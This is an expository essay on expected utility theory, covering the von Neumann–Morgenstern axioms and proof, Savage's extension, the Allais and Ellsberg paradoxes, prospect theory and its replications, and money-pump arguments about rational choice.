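# Expected utility theory and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as a model of rational agents

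## The four axioms and the theorem they prove

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks options by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, where they proved a theorem that derives this rule from a few conditions on an agent's preferences. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists rely on the theorem when they use the theory to model people, as do many philosophers who defend the theory as a standard of rational choice and some AI researchers who have used it to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

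### From expected money to utility

An older rule ranked gambles by expected money, calculated by multiplying each possible gain by its probability and adding up the results. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli attacked this rule in 1738 in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (English translation 1954). He imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that pays either twenty thousand ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The ticket is worth ten thousand ducats by the older rule. Bernoulli thought the man could sensibly sell it for nine thousand, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. A rule based only on the possible gains and their probabilities cannot explain this difference, because under such a rule the ticket is worth the same to both men.

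Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the gains instead of their monetary value. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. In one of his examples, a Petersburg merchant is waiting for goods worth 10,000 rubles to arrive from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred sink on that route, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss is 500 rubles, so a merchant who maximizes expected money wouldn't buy it. Under logarithmic utility, he should insure if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and anyone with more than about 14,243 rubles can sensibly sell him the policy.

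Bernoulli kept the averaging from the old rule without arguing for it separately, and his logarithm was a guess about typical people. He allowed exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who is two thousand ducats short of his ransom and may value that sum more than a poorer man does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked in the opposite direction, starting with preferences between gambles and deriving the utilities from them.

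### The axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery with probability 1. For lotteries X and Z, the mixture pX + (1−p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The proof assumes that only the final probabilities matter, so a 50% chance of getting a ticket that wins 40% of the time is the same lottery as a 20% chance of winning the same prize.

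X ≿ Y means that the agent regards X as at least as good as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. It is indifferent, written X ~ Y, when both hold. If neither holds, the agent does not rank the two.

Indifference between two options can look the same from outside as having no ranking of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson doubt that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Suppose that an agent has no preference between these, and then someone adds a free book for each new reader. An agent that was indifferent will now prefer the first option, because any improvement breaks a tie. If the agent still has no preference, it has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that persists after a small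 improvement to one option.

The four axioms are these:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. In symbols, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. In symbols, if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixtures of X and Z are better than Y and others are worse. In symbols, if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.
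4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. In symbols, for every Z and every p above 0 and up to 1, X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≿ pY + (1−p)Z.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps, and how strong a requirement this is depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, which means the axiom requires almost nothing, since an agent that has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement about which option is better, and many see nothing irrational in having no judgement. A popular weaker requirement is only that the agent could fill its gaps without violating the other axioms.

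Transitivity has critics too. A buyer might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks, and the philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that in such cases nothing guarantees a consistent order. John Broome's answer is that a fully described car is as good as it is, whatever stands next to it in the showroom. (The better-known defence, that an agent with circular preferences would pay to go round in circles, is an argument about hypothetical trades and plays no part in the theorem.)

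Continuity means that, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth accepting for a modest gain. Many people balk at this when the bad outcome is death and the gain is $10. But Steele and Stefánsson point out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries some chance of death.

A coin flip illustrates the case for independence. Heads gives the agent X or Y, whichever it picked, and tails gives Z either way. If the coin lands tails, the choice made no difference, so it seems that only the comparison of X with Y should matter. People nonetheless violate the axiom in experiments. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the axiom, and its absence caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud found in 1952 that their framework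 already contained it. The framework's axioms dealt with classes of equally good lotteries, and mixing such classes assumes that one equally good lottery can replace another. Fishburn and Wakker trace the first printed statements of independence to 1950 papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash. The list of axioms that most textbooks use goes back to N. E. Jensen in 1967.

### The proof

Suppose an agent satisfies the axioms and there are finitely many outcomes. Completeness and transitivity imply that the agent can rank the outcomes, perhaps with ties, so there is a worst outcome w and a best outcome b. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent among all lotteries and any constant utility function describes its preferences, so suppose that b ≻ w. Let B(p) be the lottery that gives b with probability p and w otherwise. The proof will use these lotteries as a scale for measuring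 utility.

Among the lotteries B(p), which give b with probability p and w otherwise, a higher chance of b is always better. Since b ≻ w, mixing both sides with w gives B(p) ≻ w for any p above 0, by independence. For any q smaller than p, replacing a share 1 − q/p of B(p) with w gives B(q). Since B(p) ≻ w, independence then gives B(p) ≻ B(q).

Next, every outcome x matches exactly one point on the ruler. Set u(w) = 0 and u(b) = 1. For an outcome x strictly between w and b, let p rise from 0 to 1. B(p) is worse than x at the start and better at the end. Completeness ensures that the agent can compare x with every B(p) along the way, and the previous step ensures that once B(p) is better than x, it stays better as p rises. So there is one boundary probability, which we call u(x). Continuity guarantees that the agent is indifferent between x and B(u(x)). If B(u(x)) were better than x, the agent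 could mix in a little w and still have something better than x, so the boundary would be lower. If it were worse, mixing in a little b would still leave it worse, so the boundary would be higher. The argument fails for an agent with a preferential gap, because such an agent may have no ranking between x and B(p) over a whole range of probabilities, and then no single number belongs to x.

Now take any lottery L, which gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The agent is indifferent between x₁ and B(u(x₁)), so by independence it can swap one for the other inside L and end up with something equally good, the rest of L being the common part. Do the same for each outcome in turn, and let transitivity link the results. What remains is a lottery over b and w alone, in which the probability of b is

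p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

This sum is the expected utility of L, or EU(L). So L ~ B(EU(L)), and likewise M ~ B(EU(M)) for any other lottery M. Since the agent always prefers a higher chance of b, transitivity gives L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) is at least as large as EU(M), which is the theorem. On this scale, the expected utility of a lottery is the probability p of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the lottery and B(p).

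To illustrate the substitution, suppose that an agent is indifferent between $400 for sure and a 60% chance of $1,000 (otherwise $0). On a scale where u($0) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, u($400) is 0.6. If it must then choose between a 90% chance of $400 and a 50% chance of $1,000, it can replace the $400 in the first lottery with a 60% chance of $1,000. That gives it a 54% chance of $1,000, since 90% of 60% is 54%, so it prefers the first lottery, even though that lottery's expected payout is $360 and the other's is $500. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, only someone whose entire fortune was about $230 would be indifferent between $400 and a 60% chance of $1,000. The theorem does not require a logarithmic curve, only that the agent's other preferences be consistent with whatever indifference it has.

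Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, also checked the proof by computer, using Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. Their version covers finite lists of outcomes and builds the utilities from a best and a worst lottery, much as above. Such a check certifies the steps but not the choice of axioms, and a small error in an axiom can have large consequences. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a version for the proof assistant Lean, printed a continuity axiom that also covers the case where X and Y tie. If X and Y are the same lottery, this axiom requires some mixture of X with the worse lottery Z to be better than X itself. Independence rules that out, so only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy both axioms.

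### What the utilities mean

The choice of 0 and 1 in the proof was arbitrary. If we instead assign $0 a utility of 10 and $1,000 a utility of 60, then $400 has a utility of 40, and every comparison between lotteries stays the same. In general, if u represents the agent's preferences, so does au + b for any constant b and any positive a, and no other utility function gives the same ranking by expected value. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ in where they place zero and in the size of a degree.

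That is still much more than a ranking of outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson show why a ranking isn't enough by comparing an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If the numbers record only the order, the 5 could just as well be a 10, which would raise the second average to 5 and reverse the comparison. Utilities from the theorem fix the ratios between differences, so we can say that, for the agent above, the gain in utility from $0 to $400 is one and a half times the gain from $400 to $1,000. They don't give meaning to the claim that $1,000 is "twice as good" as something, or that it is better for one agent than for another. Two people can have identical utilities even if one is thrilled by the best outcome and the other finds it only the least bad.

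Conversely, an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Any two real numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. If one number lies strictly between two others, some weighted averages of the outer two fall above it and some below, which gives continuity. Adding the same amount to both sides of an inequality preserves it, which gives independence. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* covers the details, including for infinite sets of outcomes. An agent therefore satisfies the axioms exactly when it maximizes expected utility, and a single violation shows that it is not maximizing the expectation of any utility function over those outcomes.

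Whether an agent's choices violate the axioms depends on which outcomes we treat as different. If winning nothing after turning down a sure $400 counts as a different outcome from simply winning nothing, because of the regret, then choices that looked like a violation can be consistent. Sometimes that distinction correctly describes what the agent cares about. But with enough freedom to split outcomes, anyone could make any pattern of choices consistent with the axioms. The axioms therefore rule out choices only once someone has settled which differences between outcomes count.

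The axioms and the theorem don't explain why an agent has the preferences it has. Utility in this sense summarizes preferences between lotteries, and need not be a quantity of pleasure or a goal the agent has in mind. According to *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, rational agents "merely act as if" they maximize expected utility, and the rule is a way to assess the results of a decision procedure, not a procedure itself. Bernoulli, for example, valued a gamble by multiplying the possible fortunes together and taking a root, which for equally likely outcomes gives their geometric mean. This ranks gambles in the same order as averaging the logarithms of the fortunes. Someone who uses his method calculates only with ducats, but the theorem still correctly describes them as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth.

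### Savage's extension

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the probabilities in a lottery are given, as they are in a casino. Most decisions don't come with known probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has weather statistics at best, and has to judge how far they apply that day. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences.

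Savage started with states of the world, which the agent does not control, and consequences, which it cares about. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Walking without an umbrella, for instance, gives a very comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains, while taking the umbrella gives a fairly comfortable walk either way. Savage took only the agent's preferences between acts as given.

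Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: states in which two acts have the same result should not affect the choice between them. Suppose that E is some event and four acts have these consequences:

| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

An agent that prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′, because only a result that the two acts share has changed. When the probabilities are known, the principle is equivalent to independence, although Fishburn and Wakker caution that the equivalence is less elementary than sometimes thought.

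The probabilities come from bets. If an agent prefers a bet that pays a prize if it rains to one that pays the same prize if it stays dry, Savage counted it as finding rain more likely. This requires that the agent's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize, and that its ranking of consequences not depend on the state, so Savage made both conditions axioms. The sure-thing principle then ensures that adding the same non-overlapping event to both sides preserves the comparison, as it does with probabilities. Suppose the agent prefers a bet on E to a bet on F, and G is a third event that overlaps with neither. Both bets pay nothing if G happens. If both are changed to pay the prize when G happens, the agent must prefer the bet on "E or G" to the bet on "F or G".

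Savage needed states that can be divided as finely as one likes to turn comparisons into numerical probabilities. Ten coin tosses, for example, have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose an agent finds them all equally likely and would rather bet on rain than on 307 of them, but would rather bet on 308 of them than on rain. The agent's probability for rain then lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. More tosses narrow the range.

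Once every event has a probability, every act is a lottery and the earlier theorem supplies the utilities. The agent ranks acts by multiplying the probability of each state by the utility of the act's consequence in that state, then adding the results. Suppose a dry walk without an umbrella has utility 1, a soaking 0 and a walk with the umbrella 0.8. If the probability of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7, so the agent takes it. Besides the axioms already mentioned, Savage needed completeness, transitivity and the assumption that the agent prefers at least one act to another. From these he derived a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Unlike the earlier theorem, this one does not have a full converse, because an agent in a world with only a few states can maximize expected utility without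 satisfying the requirement that states divide finely.

The result shows that an agent chooses as if it had certain beliefs, which may differ from its actual beliefs. Take an agent that thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, but for whom everything matters twice as much in the rain. It bets exactly like an agent that gives rain a probability of two thirds, and its preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Steele and Stefánsson accept, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, that the derived probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, though they think that inference to the best explanation favours taking them as real. That seems fair for people, who can also tell us what they believe, but the inference is weaker for an agent known only by its choices.

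Savage's framework also has trouble with realistic decisions. It requires preferences over every pairing of states with consequences, including absurd ones, such as an act that yields a rain-soaked walk on a dry day. And the sure-thing principle is plausible only if the agent's choice does not affect which state obtains. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot treat "I live to eighty" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar derivation in 1926, without a full proof. In the 1960s, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a rival theory that allows acts to change the probabilities and does without the sure-thing principle, but it no longer yields a unique probability function.

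## Experiments on how people choose

An agent satisfies the four axioms exactly when it maximizes expected utility, so experimenters can test the theory without measuring anyone's utilities. They only need to find a set of choices that could not maximize expected utility under any utility function. Economists and psychologists have collected such choices since the 1950s, and few now doubt that people make them. Researchers still argue about how often people do so, under what conditions, and whether the choices are mistakes.

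### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais proposed the best-known test in 1953, with prizes in francs. In the dollar version that later experimenters used, people choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

- A: $1 million for sure
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

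Many people choose A and D. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers A and maximizes expected utility must have

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Someone who prefers D must have

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are. A strong dislike of risk doesn't reconcile them, because anyone cautious enough to take A should also take C.

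It is easier to see how independence comes in if a raffle with 100 numbered tickets decides the prizes:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Without the last column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. When Savage first saw Allais's problem, he made choices that violated his own theory. He then used the raffle to convince himself that he had made an error. *Savage's Response to Allais as Broomean Reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines his reasoning.

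Allais offered his problem as a thought experiment. In their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version with smaller hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds. Of 72 people, 82% preferred 2,400 pounds for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

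In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a similar pair of choices, and 53% showed the Allais pattern. The payoffs depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index instead of a raffle ticket. This version also weakens the defence that people are sensibly avoiding regret. In both choices, the gamble paid nothing over one range of the index where the safer option would have paid $25,000. Gamblers had the same thing to regret each time, so regret cannot explain why people gambled in one choice and not in the other.

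### The Ellsberg paradox

Allais told people every probability. Savage's theory is meant to work even when people aren't told the probabilities, but Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described a case where it seems to fail. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You will draw one ball. First, you choose between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. Then you choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

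People very often pick red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. The sure-thing principle rules out this combination, because the two choices differ only in what a yellow ball pays, and within each choice both bets pay the same on yellow. No probability b of drawing black fits the combination either. Red has a probability of 1/3, so picking red means that b is below 1/3. The bet on red or yellow has a 1 − b chance of winning and the bet on black or yellow has a 2/3 chance, so picking the latter means that 2/3 is greater than 1 − b, and b is therefore above 1/3. Choosing different utilities doesn't remove the contradiction, since every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

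People usually choose the bets with known chances. Ellsberg called the other bets ambiguous, meaning that information about their probabilities is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets whose probabilities are known. One rule that leads to the usual choices is to judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning, given what is known about the urn. That chance is 1/3 for red and zero for black, since there may be no black balls. It is 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Someone who follows this rule therefore chooses red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

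Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, mostly from people who knew the theory well. Later experiments confirmed the pattern but also suggest that ambiguity aversion is neither universal nor always strong. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people often prefer a vague bet on a subject they know well to a matched bet with known chances. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, used a similar urn to look for the point where people become indifferent between the two kinds of bet, and found ambiguity aversion "only as a secondary phenomenon".

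### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose rather than how they should choose. It replaces utility with a value function defined on gains and losses, and probabilities with decision weights.

People measure gains and losses from a reference point, usually their current situation. Bernoulli defined utility on total wealth, so a $20 bet on a coin toss is a choice between wealth W and an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) found this unrealistic because people don't think about small sums that way. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman imagines Jack and Jill, who each have 5 million today. Yesterday Jack had 1 million and Jill had 9 million. Bernoulli's theory implies that they are equally happy, because their wealth is now the same.

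In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin gave a mathematical argument for the same conclusion. If a person with diminishing marginal utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, an extra dollar must lose at least 9% of its value to them for every $210 they gain. This compounds so fast that they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Many people would refuse the first bet, but few would refuse the second if the possible gain were large enough, so diminishing marginal utility of wealth cannot explain their caution about small stakes. Rabin's result counts against Bernoulli's use of total wealth as the outcome more than against the four axioms, which allow outcomes to be gains and losses. But an agent that cares about gains and losses may rank the same final fortunes differently when its starting point changes.

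Under prospect theory, people refuse the small bet because of loss aversion, which means that losses weigh more than equal gains. In the 1992 experiment, the median subject needed an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. Tversky and Kahneman fitted this value function:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

People also treat a change from 99% to certainty as more important than a change from 10% to 11%. The theory captures this with a weighting function:

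w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.055, and a 99% chance about 0.91. All these parameters are medians from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts.

The 1979 version applied the weights to each probability separately, which could make an option look better than one that beats it in every respect. The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, avoids this by weighting the chance of doing at least so well. The decision weight of a gain x is

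π(x) = w(chance of x or more) − w(chance of more than x),

and the weight of a loss is w(chance of losing that much or more) minus w(chance of losing more). The value of a gamble is the sum of π(x)v(x) over its outcomes.

In one choice, the gamble offers a 33% chance of 2,500 pounds and a 66% chance of 2,400. The theory gives the best prize a weight of w(0.33), or 0.334, and the next a weight of w(0.99) − w(0.33), or 0.577. Since v(2,500) is about 978 and v(2,400) about 943, the gamble is worth 0.334 × 978 + 0.577 × 943, or about 871. The sure 2,400 pounds is worth 943, so the theory predicts that people take it. In the other choice, the 33% chance of 2,500 is worth about 327 and the 34% chance of 2,400 about 320, so the theory predicts that people switch to the larger prize, as the subjects did in 1979.

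With the same parameters, gamble B in Allais's original problem is worth about one and a half times as much as a sure $1 million, although many people prefer the million. The students had faced gambles of no more than $400, and a value function that is almost straight over that range does not reliably show how people value millions.

In an experiment with 25 students, the median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. For losses, the median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for sure, and a 95% chance only as bad as losing $84 for sure. So people favored gambles with a small chance of a gain and would pay extra to avoid unlikely losses, but they gambled to escape losses that were nearly certain. The full pattern appeared in 22 of the students.

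### How well the findings hold up

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, put 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. That paper drew its conclusions from 13 contrasts between questions, and 12 of them replicated in the pooled data. Most of the effects (77%) were smaller than in 1979. The least reliable was the reflection effect, in which people who are cautious about gains take risks to avoid losses.

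Ruggeri and colleagues calculate that prospect theory can account for 91% of the choices and expected utility theory for about 44%. That comparison favours prospect theory, because prospect theory also allows everything that expected utility theory allows. In a problem like Allais's, prospect theory fits three of the four possible pairs of answers, so someone answering at random would conform to it 75% of the time. A fairer comparison is between the 47% of choices that fit only prospect theory and the 9% that fit neither theory. Errors equally likely in either direction would not produce such a gap.

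How often people show the Allais pattern depends heavily on the design of the experiment. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It appears most reliably when the prizes are huge and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter presents each option as a plain list of probabilities. In one of the studies they analysed, by John Conlisk in 1989, 44% of people chose A and D in Allais's original problem and 7% chose B and C. When Conlisk split the same lotteries into steps, 11% chose A and D and 17% chose B and C. In another laboratory study, students chose A and D 29% of the time when the top prize was in the millions and 5% of the time when it was about $28.

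It is hard to tell whether real money makes people more likely to obey the axioms, because experimenters who pay it almost always offer small prizes. Among the experiments with real payments, Blavatskyy and colleagues found that larger prizes made the Allais pattern more common. The probabilities matter as well. In Allais's problem, 10% and 11% look nearly the same, so it is easy to choose the larger prize. When B instead differs from A by an extra 25% chance of the top prize and a 25% chance of nothing, the pattern can reverse. In one such experiment with 70 people and real money, 44% chose the equivalents of B and C, and 4% made the usual choices. Choosing B and C also violates independence. The reversal is also a problem for prospect theory, because the 1992 weighting function cannot produce it with any value function.

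Another dispute concerns the common ratio effect, which Allais also discovered. In 1979, 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects preferred 3,000 pounds for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the experimenters divided both chances by four, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. This switch violates independence, but occasional mistakes could explain some of it. Suppose a person prefers the safer option in both choices, but makes mistakes more often when two options are close in expected utility. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so this person will mistakenly pick the riskier option more often.

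In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to remove this distortion by asking 900 people for valuations instead of choices. They found no systematic preference of the kind the effect seems to reveal. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) that the valuation tests are also biased and have little predictive power even if people maximize expected utility. McGranaghan's group has since tested a wider range of lotteries, and in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026) it reports regularities that contradict the leading alternatives to expected utility theory. The evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose is therefore stronger than the evidence for any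 particular replacement.

The violations may also have little to do with risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) had people value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain, which is a complicated description of $2.50. People valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They showed what looked like probability weighting and loss aversion, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities or possible losses. Many apparent attitudes to risk may therefore be failures to work out what an option is worth.

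Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing design. The similarity came from the three quarters of subjects who had made errors on the comprehension questions. In his reply, Oprea (2025) showed that the effect survives among the remaining quarter when measured by the mean instead of the median. Both could be right, since a minority making large errors can shift a mean without moving the median. If so, the data show that complexity can produce these patterns in some people, but not that it explains the choices of a typical person who understood the task.

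### Do people stand by their choices?

People who miscalculate will usually accept a correction. Savage corrected his choices on Allais's problem, but Ellsberg reports that Savage and others still wanted to violate the sure-thing principle on the urn problem after reflection. Other people in Ellsberg's circle, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Some of those who violated them did so cheerfully, while one felt guilty and did more analysis.

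Paul Slovic and Tversky ran a more formal test in 1974. They gave 29 students the problems of Allais and Ellsberg, showed them written arguments against their choices, and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated Savage's principle did not change their minds. The sample was small and the money imaginary, but Humphrey and Kruse, in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom Now?*, obtained the same result with 147 people who had real incentives and also read arguments for the option they had turned down.

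Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, came to a more favourable conclusion about the axioms. They first asked people which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with money at stake. The subjects then chose between lotteries and had a chance to reconsider when their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. According to the study's appendix, 60% of subjects selected all six of the standard axioms offered. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included control rules to catch people who would agree to anything, and about a third of subjects selected at least one of these. Only 39% selected every axiom and no control rule.

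Part of the disagreement probably comes from whether people consider the axiom before or after they choose. A rule such as independence sounds harmless in the abstract, and people who have just endorsed it may feel pressure to be consistent when an experimenter points out that their choices conflict with it. People who meet the argument only after choosing may feel pressure to defend their choice. Herweg and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, note that both approaches involve some "education" or "preaching". There is also no agreed test for a mistake. Sprenger (2026) lists criteria ranging from misunderstanding how actions lead to consequences to violating the axioms.

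Better experiments could settle which principles people accept after careful thought. That would be direct evidence about what is rational if rationality consists in following the principles one would accept on reflection, though it might show that different people are rational in different ways. But if the axioms bind an agent whether or not it accepts them, what most people accept doesn't determine whether the axioms are correct. Most people could get a hard sum wrong, and we could show the mistake by counting. We have no comparable check on a preference for A and D, so a defender of independence has to show that this preference is bad by the agent's own standards.

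## Arguments from hypothetical trades and gambles

Defenders of the axioms have used money pumps to argue that violating the axioms is irrational. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. The trades don't have to take place, because the argument is that something must be wrong with preferences that would lead an agent to pay for what it could have kept for free.

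### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap anything for something it prefers. It starts with A, pays $1 to swap it for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and $3 less. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) shows how someone could come to have such preferences. A job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay. But the assistant professorship pays $1,000 more than the full professorship, which is enough for the candidate to prefer it.

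An agent that knows which offers are coming can escape this pump. It foresees that it would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A and less money. It prefers C to that, so it stops after the first swap and keeps C. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The agent starts with A and can swap it for A minus $1, then for B, then for C, but the offers end once it accepts one. If it refused the first two offers, it would accept the third, because it prefers C to A. It prefers B to C, so it would accept B at the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with B, and the agent prefers A minus $1 to B. It accepts the first offer and loses a dollar, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three.

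Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a money pump for people with Allais preferences. Such a person prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss decides whether the person gets to play, and a switch determines whether playing yields $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch from the million to the gamble. If the toss lets the person play, the choice is now between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to move the switch back.

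A person with foresight can avoid this pump too, but Gustafsson again has a version that works on them. This time the switch starts on the gamble. The person knows that, after a lucky toss, they would accept an offer to switch to the sure million. Leaving that offer open therefore amounts to having a 50% chance of $1 million, and they would rather have the 45% chance of $5 million. So they pay a penny in advance to have the offer withdrawn, even though they could have declined it later.

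### Resolute choice

These money pumps fail against an agent that plans at the start to refuse the later offers and keeps to that plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this policy in 1990 and called it resolute choice. Under this policy, the agent's later choices depend on what it turned down earlier.

Gustafsson thinks that only the options still open should affect a choice. If an agent's preferences include everything it cares about, then refusing a trade that it prefers to make is irrational, whatever it planned. An agent that changes its preferences to fit the plan avoids the loss by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to discredit. If the agent instead cares about sticking to plans for their own sake, Gustafsson accuses it of caring about a sunk cost.

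This is more convincing against circular preferences than against Allais preferences. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows from two conditions: the agent carries out its plans, and at each point it considers only what is still possible. Someone who rejects independence can reject the second condition for the same reason. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is, and not just about each outcome weighted by its probability. She starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

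u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(chance of xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best. Let r(p) = p², and let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In Allais's original problem, the sure million is then worth 1 and the gamble against it 0.990, while the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.012 and the 10% chance of $5 million 0.020. The agent chooses as most of Allais's defenders would. Cumulative prospect theory weights probabilities in a similar way, but Buchak is defending this attitude to risk as rational.

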